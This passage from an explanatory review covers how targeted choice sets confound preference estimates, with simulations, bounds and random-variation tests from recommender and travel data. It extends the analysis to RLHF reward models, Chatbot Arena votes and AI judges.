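*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) simulates a recommender that learns from such choices. The recommender offered 10,000 people 16 choice sets each, and every set contained three monthly transport plans and the option of buying none. The plans in the first two sets were random. After that, the recommender estimated each person's tastes from their choices so far and offered the three plans, out of ten, that it expected them to like most. The analyst then fitted a model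 in which tastes vary between people, like a mixed logit with a continuous range of types.

| Choice sets used in the estimate | Average value of access to public transport | Average value of having any plan |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.96 | −0.50 |
| 3 only | 1.91 | 0.99 |
| 3 to 8 | 1.04 | −0.26 |
| 3 to 16 | 1.00 | −0.42 |

With the complete history, the estimates are close to the truth, even though the system matched the third set to each person's tastes. The system's only information about those tastes came from the recorded choices, so once the model includes those choices, the probability of being offered a particular third set no longer depends on the unknown tastes. That probability is then a constant factor in the likelihood and doesn't affect which parameters fit best. If the analyst drops the first two sets, the third set carries information about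 tastes that the model doesn't use. The resulting bias shrinks as later choices reveal the same tastes, but part of it remains after fourteen sets.

This solution requires that the system used nothing but the recorded choices, that it began with sets unrelated to taste, and that tastes stayed the same throughout. It would not help with the Expedia bookings, which lack the guests' full histories.

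For systems whose early records are missing or too large to use, *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models* (Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, 2023) proposes a correction based on instruments, which affect the options people see but are unrelated to their individual tastes. Its instruments are the options the system would have offered without personalisation. A control function works in two stages, which *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation* (2022) sets out for a model of travel demand. The analyst first predicts the options' features from the instruments, then adds the prediction errors to the utility.

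On a hotel site, the prediction error would measure how much livelier the hotels shown to a guest were than those an average guest would have seen for the same search. A large error suggests that the system predicted the guest would like nightlife, and the model can use the error as a stand-in for the missing covariate. The method recovered the population's average tastes, especially when the system had a long history with each person. It understated how much tastes differ, because the prediction errors account for some of the differences, but the analyst can calculate the full variation from the results. Tomlinson and colleagues also considered instruments but warned that they are hard to find for choice data. A company that records its unpersonalised recommendations would have an instrument.

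## What can be learned without data about the choosers

Many datasets record only choice sets and choices. Fixed preferences can explain any such data if choice sets are assigned to people in the right way, and so can preferences that depend on context. No test on these records alone can therefore distinguish the two explanations. An analyst can still predict choices under the same assignment process, group people by the sets they saw, or calculate limits on what the whole population would choose. Distinguishing the explanations requires some random variation in the choice sets.

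### Prediction under the same assignment

Tomlinson and colleagues accept using context models for prediction, whatever causes the violations of IIA, as long as the same process keeps generating the choice sets. For example, a hotel site can use an LCL to forecast next month's bookings if it keeps selecting which hotels to show the way it does now.

This condition is easy to break by accident, because a site often fits a model to select better pages. Showing those pages changes the assignment, so the model's forecasts may no longer hold.

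### Grouping people by the sets they saw

A choice set can stand in for missing covariates. Tomlinson and colleagues imagine a recommender that offers one user two romances and another user two dramas. Given a choice between a romance and a drama, the first user would probably pick the romance. Their method groups people with similar choice sets and fits a separate logit to each group. It can predict how people already in the data would choose from new sets, but it cannot assign anyone outside the data to a group.

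In the pet example, the natural groups are the 200 people who saw a fish and the 120 who did not. In the first group 70% chose a dog, and in the second 50% did. Two separate logits fit these shares exactly, and so does a CDM. If the shop stopped offering fish to the first group, the CDM predicts that the dog's share in that group would fall to 50%, while the separate logits predict that it would stay at 70%.

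The separate logits are right here, because the first group consists mostly of dog people. Averaging the two groups by size also gives the correct population share of 62.5%. But if the fish had made dogs more attractive, the CDM would have been right. Grouping does not show whether the fish had this effect, because it assumes fixed preferences within each group.

#### When the groups can be recovered

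Tomlinson and colleagues analyse the method with a stochastic block model, a standard model of networks that contain hidden groups. Each viewer and film has a type, and a line connects a viewer to every film in their choice set. A film enters the set with one probability if it matches the viewer's type and a lower probability if it doesn't.

An existing theorem about such networks guarantees that an algorithm can recover everyone's type with high probability if the two probabilities differ enough. The required difference is larger when there are many types, or when the smallest type has few viewers or few films relative to the size of the network.

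The number of films matters because each viewer supplies only one choice set. Suppose there are ten romances and ten dramas, and each viewer has a 50% chance of being shown each film in their favorite genre and a 10% chance of being shown each film in the other. A romance fan is shown five romances and one drama on average, but about 3% of romance fans are shown at least as many dramas as romances. Adding more viewers would not reveal what those fans like.

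#### Online shopping

Tomlinson and colleagues tried the method on YOOCHOOSE, the online shopping data in which a customer's clicks form the choice set for a purchase. They sorted the products into 29 categories and used spectral co-clustering to divide the choice sets into two to ten groups. Spectral co-clustering searches for groups of customers who clicked on the same groups of categories, without using data on what they bought.

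Separate logits for these groups fitted the purchases much better than separate logits for random groups of the same sizes, so the improvement did not come just from having more parameters. They also fitted much better than a mixed logit with the same number of types, which has to infer the types from purchases alone.

The comparison shows that clicks contain information about what people will buy. It doesn't show why, because a customer's group depends entirely on the choice set. The grouped logits are therefore a kind of context model, so real context effects would improve their fit too. YOOCHOOSE also has no purchases from randomly assigned sets, so it cannot show whether the method predicts well when the sets change.

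### Bounds on what everyone would choose

Wang uses a piece of information that most analyses discard, namely how often each choice set occurs. In his example of a food-delivery app, half of the users prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. The app adds Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant, mainly to the pages of sushi lovers, and nobody orders from it. For every 100 users, the records look like this:

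| Page | Order from Aki | Order from Bella Napoli | Order from Chiyo | Aki's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aki and Bella Napoli | 5 | 45 | – | 10% |
| All three | 45 | 5 | 0 | 90% |

Chiyo looks like an extremely effective decoy. Now assume that each user has a fixed ranking of the restaurants. Every user in the table saw both Aki and Bella Napoli. The fifty who ordered from Aki would do so again if those were the only options, and the other fifty would order from Bella Napoli. Aki's share would therefore be 50% if everyone saw the two-restaurant page.

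If everyone saw all three restaurants, the 45 users who chose Aki over Chiyo would choose Aki again, but the five who ordered from Aki without seeing Chiyo might choose Chiyo instead. Adding Chiyo to every page would therefore leave Aki's share at 50% or reduce it to no less than 45%.

In general, let $d(B,a)$ be the proportion of all records in which someone faced the set $B$ and chose $a$. The share of the population that would choose $a$ from the set $A$ then satisfies

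$$\sum_{B \supseteq A} d(B,a) \;\le\; \rho^*(a \mid A) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{B \ni a}\; \sum_{b \in A \cap B,\; b \ne a} d(B,b) .$$

The lower bound counts people who chose $a$ when everything in $A$ was available. The upper bound excludes people who chose another member of $A$ when $a$ was also available. Wang proves that no narrower bounds can be derived from the data without further assumptions. The bounds also apply to choice sets that never occurred in the data.

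How often the app shows each set of restaurants makes a large difference. Suppose it shows Chiyo to only 2% of users, and Aki's observed share is still 10% without Chiyo and 90% with it. Then only 11.6% of users prefer Aki to Bella Napoli. If everyone saw all three restaurants, Aki's share would be between 1.8% and 11.6%, far below the observed 90%.

#### Wide bounds for San Francisco commuters

Bounds from real data can be much wider. Among the San Francisco commuters whose lists differed only by a bicycle, 72% of the 1,661 without a bicycle on their list drove alone, as did 83% of the 829 with one. Wang's formula implies that between 76% and 81% of these 2,490 people would drive alone if nobody could cycle, and between 28% and 76% if everybody could. The second range is wide because about 1,200 people without a bicycle on their list drove alone, and the formula allows for the possibility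 that all of them would rather have cycled.

#### Fixed preferences are an assumption

The bounds cap the apparent decoy effect at zero, as Wang writes, because they assume fixed rankings, under which adding an option can never raise another's share. Suppose instead that the app chose each user's page by coin toss and that Chiyo really raised Aki's share from 10% to 90%. The records would be identical, so the formula would give the same bounds and wrongly cap the effect at zero.

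The bounds still help test the assumption of fixed rankings, because they predict the result of an experiment. If the app showed all three restaurants to a random sample of users and clearly more than half ordered from Aki, the assumption would be wrong.

### Several markets with the same assignment rule

Wang also shows how to get exact answers instead of bounds by using data from several markets. The method assumes that the app assigns pages by the same rule in every market and that a user's chance of seeing a page depends only on what that user would choose from it. For example, everyone who would order from Aki on the two-restaurant page must have the same chance of seeing that page.

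Let $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ be the unknown chances of seeing the two-restaurant page for people who would choose Aki and Bella Napoli from it. Dividing the observed proportion of Aki orders by $\gamma_a$ gives Aki's share if everyone saw the page, and the same works for Bella Napoli with $\gamma_b$. The two resulting shares must add up to 1 in every city:

$$\frac{d_m(a)}{\gamma_a} + \frac{d_m(b)}{\gamma_b} = 1 \quad \text{for each city } m .$$

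| City | Saw two restaurants and chose Aki | Saw two restaurants and chose Bella Napoli | Aki's share if everyone saw two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% | 60% |
| 3 | 3% | 63% | 30% |

The first two cities give two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is $\gamma_a = 0.1$ and $\gamma_b = 0.9$. These are the true chances in the example, and they give the shares in the last column. The solution also holds for the third city, where $0.03/0.1 + 0.63/0.9 = 1$. The page with three restaurants has three unknown chances, so it needs three cities. Tastes must also differ enough between cities, or the equations will repeat one another.

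Unlike the bounds, this method can produce evidence against fixed preferences. If the app assigned pages by coin toss and Chiyo really made Aki more attractive, solving the equations would correctly recover the random assignment. Aki's estimated share would be higher with Chiyo on the page than without, which is impossible under fixed rankings. Wang points out that such a contradiction would not show which assumption had failed.

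The assumptions about assignment may well be wrong in practice. A recommender that learns from past orders will probably treat someone who eats only sushi differently from someone who slightly prefers it to pizza, although both would choose Aki. The assignment rule also differs between cities if the company is testing a new version in one of them. The number of options is another obstacle, because a page of 30 hotels would require at least 30 markets in which people saw the same 30 hotels.

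### Ways to obtain random variation

The most direct solution is to give a small share of users random choice sets. A company that does not want to do this may be able to use randomness already in its software. The method of Athey and colleagues records an alternative that the system could have shown. The method is especially simple if the software draws two candidate pages for each user by the same random process, shows one by coin toss and records both.

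In the pet shop, each page for a cat person has a 25% chance of including a fish, and each page for a dog person has a 75% chance. The chance that a customer's two candidates differ is $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or 37.5%, for both types. Of the 320 customers, 120 (30 cat people and 90 dog people) therefore have one candidate with a fish and one without. The coin toss divides each type about equally between the two pages. The dog's share is then 62.5% on both pages, and the shop doesn't need to know the probability of each page.

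The other 200 customers have two candidates of the same kind and provide no comparison. Athey and colleagues leave such people out, because including them would pull the estimated effect towards zero. The result therefore describes only people whose candidates differ, and a site that targets its users very precisely will have few of them.

The second candidate must come from the same random process, so a page that always finishes second in the site's ranking does not qualify. An analyst who can rerun the software can check this by testing whether, among customers for whom 30% of the new draws include a fish, about 30% originally saw one.

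Pages also differ in several ways at once. Expensive hotels tend to have more stars, so comparing an expensive page with a cheap one measures the combined effect of all their differences. That may be the right measure for deciding which kind of page to show, but testing a particular context effect requires more control. The software could build pairs of pages that are identical except for one hotel, and the analyst could then check whether the odds of choosing one shared hotel over another differ between the two pages.

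#### Stock-outs and software tests

Shops unintentionally remove an option when a product sells out. Wang mentions a study that used stock-outs in vending machines, where the researchers could see which products were left. Nobody chose the remaining products to suit the next customer, but stock-outs are not entirely random. Water sells out on hot days, when the next customers probably want a cold drink too. Comparing purchases shortly before and after a product runs out reduces this problem, if the analyst leaves out the purchase of the last unit.

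When a site tests a new ranking algorithm, it assigns users at random to the old or new version, and this assignment can serve as an instrument. Athey and colleagues describe earlier work that used such experiments to estimate the effect of an item's position on the page. To study context effects, an analyst would have to assume that the version affects choices only by changing which products are in the choice set. The assumption fails if the new version also changes the order of the products.

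### Expedia's randomly sorted searches

The Expedia searches in random order are an experiment of this general kind. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, used them to measure the effect of a hotel's position. Moving a hotel 20 places down the page reduced its odds of a booking by about 60%. Position made no difference to bookings among the hotels that guests had clicked on.

Ursu also checked whether the two groups of guests were comparable. The proportion of searches in random order was constant throughout the day, and the two groups' trips were very similar. Among searches without a booking, guests in the random group searched about two days further ahead of their trips than the other group (the average for all guests was 39 days). Among searches with a booking, the groups did not differ significantly. These checks make the earlier doubts about the assignment of guests less serious.

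Random order does not guarantee random choice sets, however. Expedia may have drawn the hotels on the first page at random from all those that matched the search, or it may have selected them as usual and then shuffled them. An analyst could check this by comparing randomly ordered pages with usual ones in destinations with many hotels. Expedia's usual ranking favours hotels with more stars and better reviews, so pages drawn at random should have lower averages on both. If the averages are the same, Expedia probably randomised only the order.

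If the sets turn out to be random, the searches could serve as a test set for context models. Ursu did not use them this way, and the studies of context models described above tested on other parts or splits of the data. The roughly 4,100 bookings should be enough for a first test. In the full data, the LCL beats the conditional logit by about 0.0085 units of log-likelihood per booking. If all of this advantage carried over to random pages, it would total about 35 units, with a standard error of roughly 8.

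The test would have to account for position, because Expedia's usual order puts the best hotels near the top. A model without position would attribute some of position's effect on bookings to hotel quality. It would then predict worse on random pages even without context effects or choice set confounding. The test would also have to account for bookings being over-represented in the data. About two thirds of the searches that Ursu analysed ended in a booking, compared with 1% on another travel site.

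### A test that separates the explanations

A company could run a cleaner test by assigning a small share of choice sets at random and the rest as usual. It would fit a context model and a fixed-preference model to each kind of data, then compare their predictions. The table shows how the context model should perform relative to the fixed-preference model, given enough data.

| What causes the pattern | Trained and tested on usual sets | Trained on usual sets, tested on random sets | Trained and tested on random sets |
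|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment only | better | worse | no better |
| Context effects only | better | better | better |
| Both | better | better or worse | better |

The pet shop's context model is an example of the first row because it did better on the usual sets and worse when a coin toss decided the sets. The middle column shows whether a company can use a model trained on its existing records to plan a new policy. The last column is the more direct test of context effects because it uses no targeted sets.

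For a fair comparison, the model with fixed preferences must be flexible enough. Even on random choice sets, a context model can outperform a plain logit because people have different tastes, as may have happened with the sushi data, or because the logit assumes the wrong noise distribution. Krause and Oosterhuis compare a logit with the exponomial model, which also has fixed utilities but a different noise distribution.

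| Options available | Logit | Exponomial model |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 88.1%, 11.9% | 88.1%, 11.9% |
| All three | 66.5%, 9.0%, 24.5% | 70.2%, 5.3%, 24.5% |

Adding the third option leaves the odds between the first two at about 7:1 in the logit but raises them to about 13:1 in the exponomial model. An analyst who compared only a logit and a CDM could mistake the increase for a context effect. The comparison should therefore include a mixed logit and a model with a more flexible noise distribution. Krause and Oosterhuis propose such a model, which learns the distribution from the choices, but have tested it only on simulated data.

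A company can test regularity without choosing the right model. If a coin toss decides which users see a version of the page with an extra option, and preferences are fixed, the extra option cannot raise an existing option's share. The company should count everyone who saw each version and treat leaving without choosing anything as one of the options. It would need about 1,600 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in an existing option's share from 50% to 55%.

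## Human comparisons used to train AI systems

Companies that build chatbots also learn from records of choices. A user writes a request (the prompt), the chatbot produces two answers, and the user or a paid annotator picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a model to many such choices and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly.

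### A logit over answers

The fitted model, or reward model, is usually a language model that gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. This score serves as the answer's utility in a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that reward models are therefore logit models of choice. Developers fit them by maximum likelihood. Unlike the conditional logit, a reward model doesn't assume that utility is linear, because the score can depend on the text in complicated ways. But it still assumes fixed preferences, because an answer's score doesn't depend on the other answer or on who is judging.

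*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training can magnify apparently minor errors in the scores. In the standard method, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the training. If people prefer one answer to another 52.5% of the time, the scores differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 20$, a chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the preferred one 88% of the time.

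### Users write their own prompts

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) model the prompt and its two answers as the treatment in a causal study. When users judge answers to their own prompts, their aims can influence both the treatment and which answer they choose. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask about specialised topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they may also like such answers more than other people do.

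A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn the preferences of the people who usually write such prompts, much as the CDM can infer from a commuter's options whether they own a car. Its predictions may then fail when someone outside that group, such as a patient, asks the same technical question.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this kind of failure on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators judged which answer was more helpful in one part of the data and which was less harmful in the other. The prompts in the two parts are also very different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also needed judgments of each part by the other standard, so they used ones that *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had generated artificially.

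Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's aim. At a 50% match rate, prompt type and aim are unrelated. At 100%, annotators who aim for helpfulness judge only helpfulness prompts, as in the original data. The table gives the share of new choices that two models predicted correctly. Both models received the annotator's aim as an input.

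| Training prompts that match the aim | Basic model, matching prompts | Adversarial model, matching prompts | Basic model, mismatched prompts | Adversarial model, mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

As the confounding grew stronger, the basic model generally predicted better on matching prompts and worse on mismatched ones. Tomlinson and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated choices. Some of the decline on mismatched prompts occurred simply because the number of mismatched training examples fell from 15,000 to none.

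The adversarial model has a separate output for each aim. During training, a second network learns to predict the annotator's aim from the model's internal representation of the text, and the model learns to make that prediction fail. This method helps as long as the training data includes some mismatched examples. When 100% of the examples are matched, positivity fails, and the adversarial model does slightly worse than the basic one on mismatched prompts.

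The experiment shows that reward models are vulnerable to this kind of confounding, but not how common it is among real chatbot users. The mismatched judgments were artificial, and the researchers set the strength of the confounding. They also knew each annotator's aim, which a chatbot company usually does not know.

#### Features that occur together

Answers can also lack the variation needed to train a reward model. In the UltraFeedback dataset, answers that follow instructions well also tend to be truthful, with a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated choices from a rule that weighted truthfulness at 0.25 and instruction-following at 0.75. They tested reward models on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

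When the two features were uncorrelated in the training data, the model predicted 64.5% of these choices correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicted 57.8% correctly, although its accuracy on pairs like those in training was 67.6%. If the features follow a normal distribution with this correlation, they favour different answers in only 14% of pairs, so the data contain little information about their relative weights.

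### The chatbot supplies the answers

The language model usually produces both answers from the prompt alone, so users' tastes can be linked to the pairs they see only through the prompt. A chatbot that remembered its users and tailored its answers to them could add confounding like that on hotel sites, but this is an analogy, and none of the experiments in this section measured the effect.

Even without such a link, the selection of answers affects what a reward model learns from people with different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences judgments but is missing from the model's input. They prove that if the data contain every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the others, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

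Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most annotators prefer A to both alternatives. Without C in the data, it would put A first. It would also put A first if the chatbot produced the pair A and B often enough to make up more than half of the comparisons, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs.

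In this example, everyone's preferences stay the same, and people see at most two answers at a time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulated training. With two possible answers, the trained model almost always gave the one the majority preferred, but when the data included a third answer, it almost always gave the other of those two. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies the related problem of near-duplicate answers in the training data.

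#### Hidden aims and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF. They trained reward models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and both together, without indicating in the input which standard the annotators had used. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

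They attribute the combined model's result to the Borda count. But their theorem describes averaging over people who compare the same answers by different standards, and in these data people judged the answers to each prompt by only one standard. Confounding between standards and prompts may therefore explain part of the result.

The proposed remedy is a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating possible disagreement. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced one such model's jailbreak rate from 32% to 13%, without making it less accurate at judging helpfulness.

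### Why longer lists of answers cause trouble

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, showed that reward models can fail badly when annotators choose from more than two answers. They used a single question, whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They also had GPT-4 simulate the annotators, instructing it to prefer informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%.

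When each of the 800 training questions came with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each came with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were now split among three GPT-4 answers. Each got about 23%, while the GPT-3.5 answer got 30%, so a logit ranks the GPT-3.5 answer as better. This similarity effect comes from a mix of fixed tastes, as in the red and blue bus example.

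Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairwise ones might help, but the problem remains if the conversion only records that the chosen answer beat each of the others. In 100 choices, the GPT-3.5 answer would be chosen 30 times and get three wins over GPT-4 each time, for a total of 90, while GPT-4 answers would be chosen 70 times and get one win over GPT-3.5 each time, for a total of 70. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would solve the problem here, because each ranking would contain three comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 would win 70% of them.

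According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers cannot identify hidden types of annotators from choices between two answers and need rankings of three or more. Longer lists therefore contain useful information about differences in taste, but a plain logit does not represent it correctly. Some developers accept this limitation. For example, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an option to reject every answer and keeps IIA as a tolerable approximation. Others have proposed alternatives to Bradley-Terry because a single score per answer cannot represent cyclic preferences, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes.

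### Votes between related chatbots

The largest test on real human judgments comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to test whether these scores correctly predict the results between related models. They added a multiplier $k_{ij}$ to the formula:

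$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of model $i$, and $k_{ij}$ is 1 for unrelated models. A multiplier above 1 means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply.

| Relation between the models | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes, same generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
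| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, while their results against other models implied it would win 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Related models also tied more often. Counting all ties lowered the first multiplier to 1.21 but hardly changed the other two.

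Biased assignment is unlikely to explain the effect, because the site chooses models based on earlier votes, not on the current voter's tastes. The effect also persisted when Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for the mix of prompts and the timing of the votes. They consider Bower and Balzano's salient feature model the closest in spirit to their findings, since people comparing two similar answers can focus on the few details that differ.

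Differences in taste among voters could also produce this pattern. Suppose everyone gives a company's new model 0.5 more utility than its old one. Half of the voters prefer the old model's style to a rival's by 2 units, and the other half prefer the rival's by 2. The old model then ties with the rival and the new one beats it 55% of the time, which implies that the new model should also beat the old one 55% of the time. In a direct comparison it wins 62% of the time, because the two share a style and the disagreement about style doesn't affect the votes. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that Arena data cannot separate this explanation from an effect of similarity on individual votes.

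They also caution against applying the result directly to reward models, because Arena scores a chatbot across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. They hypothesize that reward models also misjudge pairs of similar answers, but they did not measure this.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators, which makes it easier to control the choice set. Bakshi and colleagues gave four AI judges three answers to choose from, two of them from closely related models. Adding the second of these related answers took votes mainly from the first, and raised the odds of a judge choosing the third answer over the first by about 10%. This is again a similarity effect. It was smaller within individual prompts, where it was clear for only two of the four judges. If a judge prefers one family of models for some prompts and a different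 family for others, combining data across prompts has the same effect as combining data from people with different tastes.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested for similarity and attraction effects in an AI system that assigns labels to short texts. Adding a label similar to a wrong one raised the odds of the correct label over that wrong one by about 10%, whereas an attraction effect would have lowered them. However, the options were labels rather than answers written for a user.

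Judges may also respond differently when comparing answers than when scoring each one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four AI judges evaluate pairs of chatbot answers. Another AI then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

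In another test, the answers were equally good by design. The judges called 2% to 7% of the pairs a tie when they compared the answers directly, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored them separately. Separate scores were less sensitive to irrelevant style, although so many equal scores could also hide small real differences. The result resembles that of the restaurant study, in which a decoy changed people's choices far more than the prices they named, but this test compared two ways of asking and did not add a third option.

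None of these experiments tested the attraction effect in people judging AI answers. Frederick and colleagues' results with pictures and tastes suggest that the effect might be weak when people compare whole texts instead of numbers, but this is also only an analogy.

### Asking people which features mattered

A choice between two answers does not show why the annotator made it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking annotators for short explanations, which could reveal the aims that confound the data. They also suggest generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

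Peng and colleagues' method asks people which item they prefer overall and which is better on each feature. It treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, the method gave more accurate reward models than overall choices alone, given the same number of choices. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered.

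The method also worked better than using overall choices alone when GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from real written descriptions of flight preferences. In another study of 36 people, 12 gave only overall choices, 12 also compared every feature, and 12 compared features and described which ones mattered. Only the second group took significantly longer than the first.

The researchers gave these participants rules for calculating how tasty each mushroom was. The study therefore shows that people can report a rule they have just learned, but does not show that they know what drives their own choices. None of the experiments used chatbot answers, and the method would be harder to apply to them. Swapping the weights of two mushrooms is easy, but Peng and colleagues note that swapping a feature such as toxicity between two texts may be difficult.
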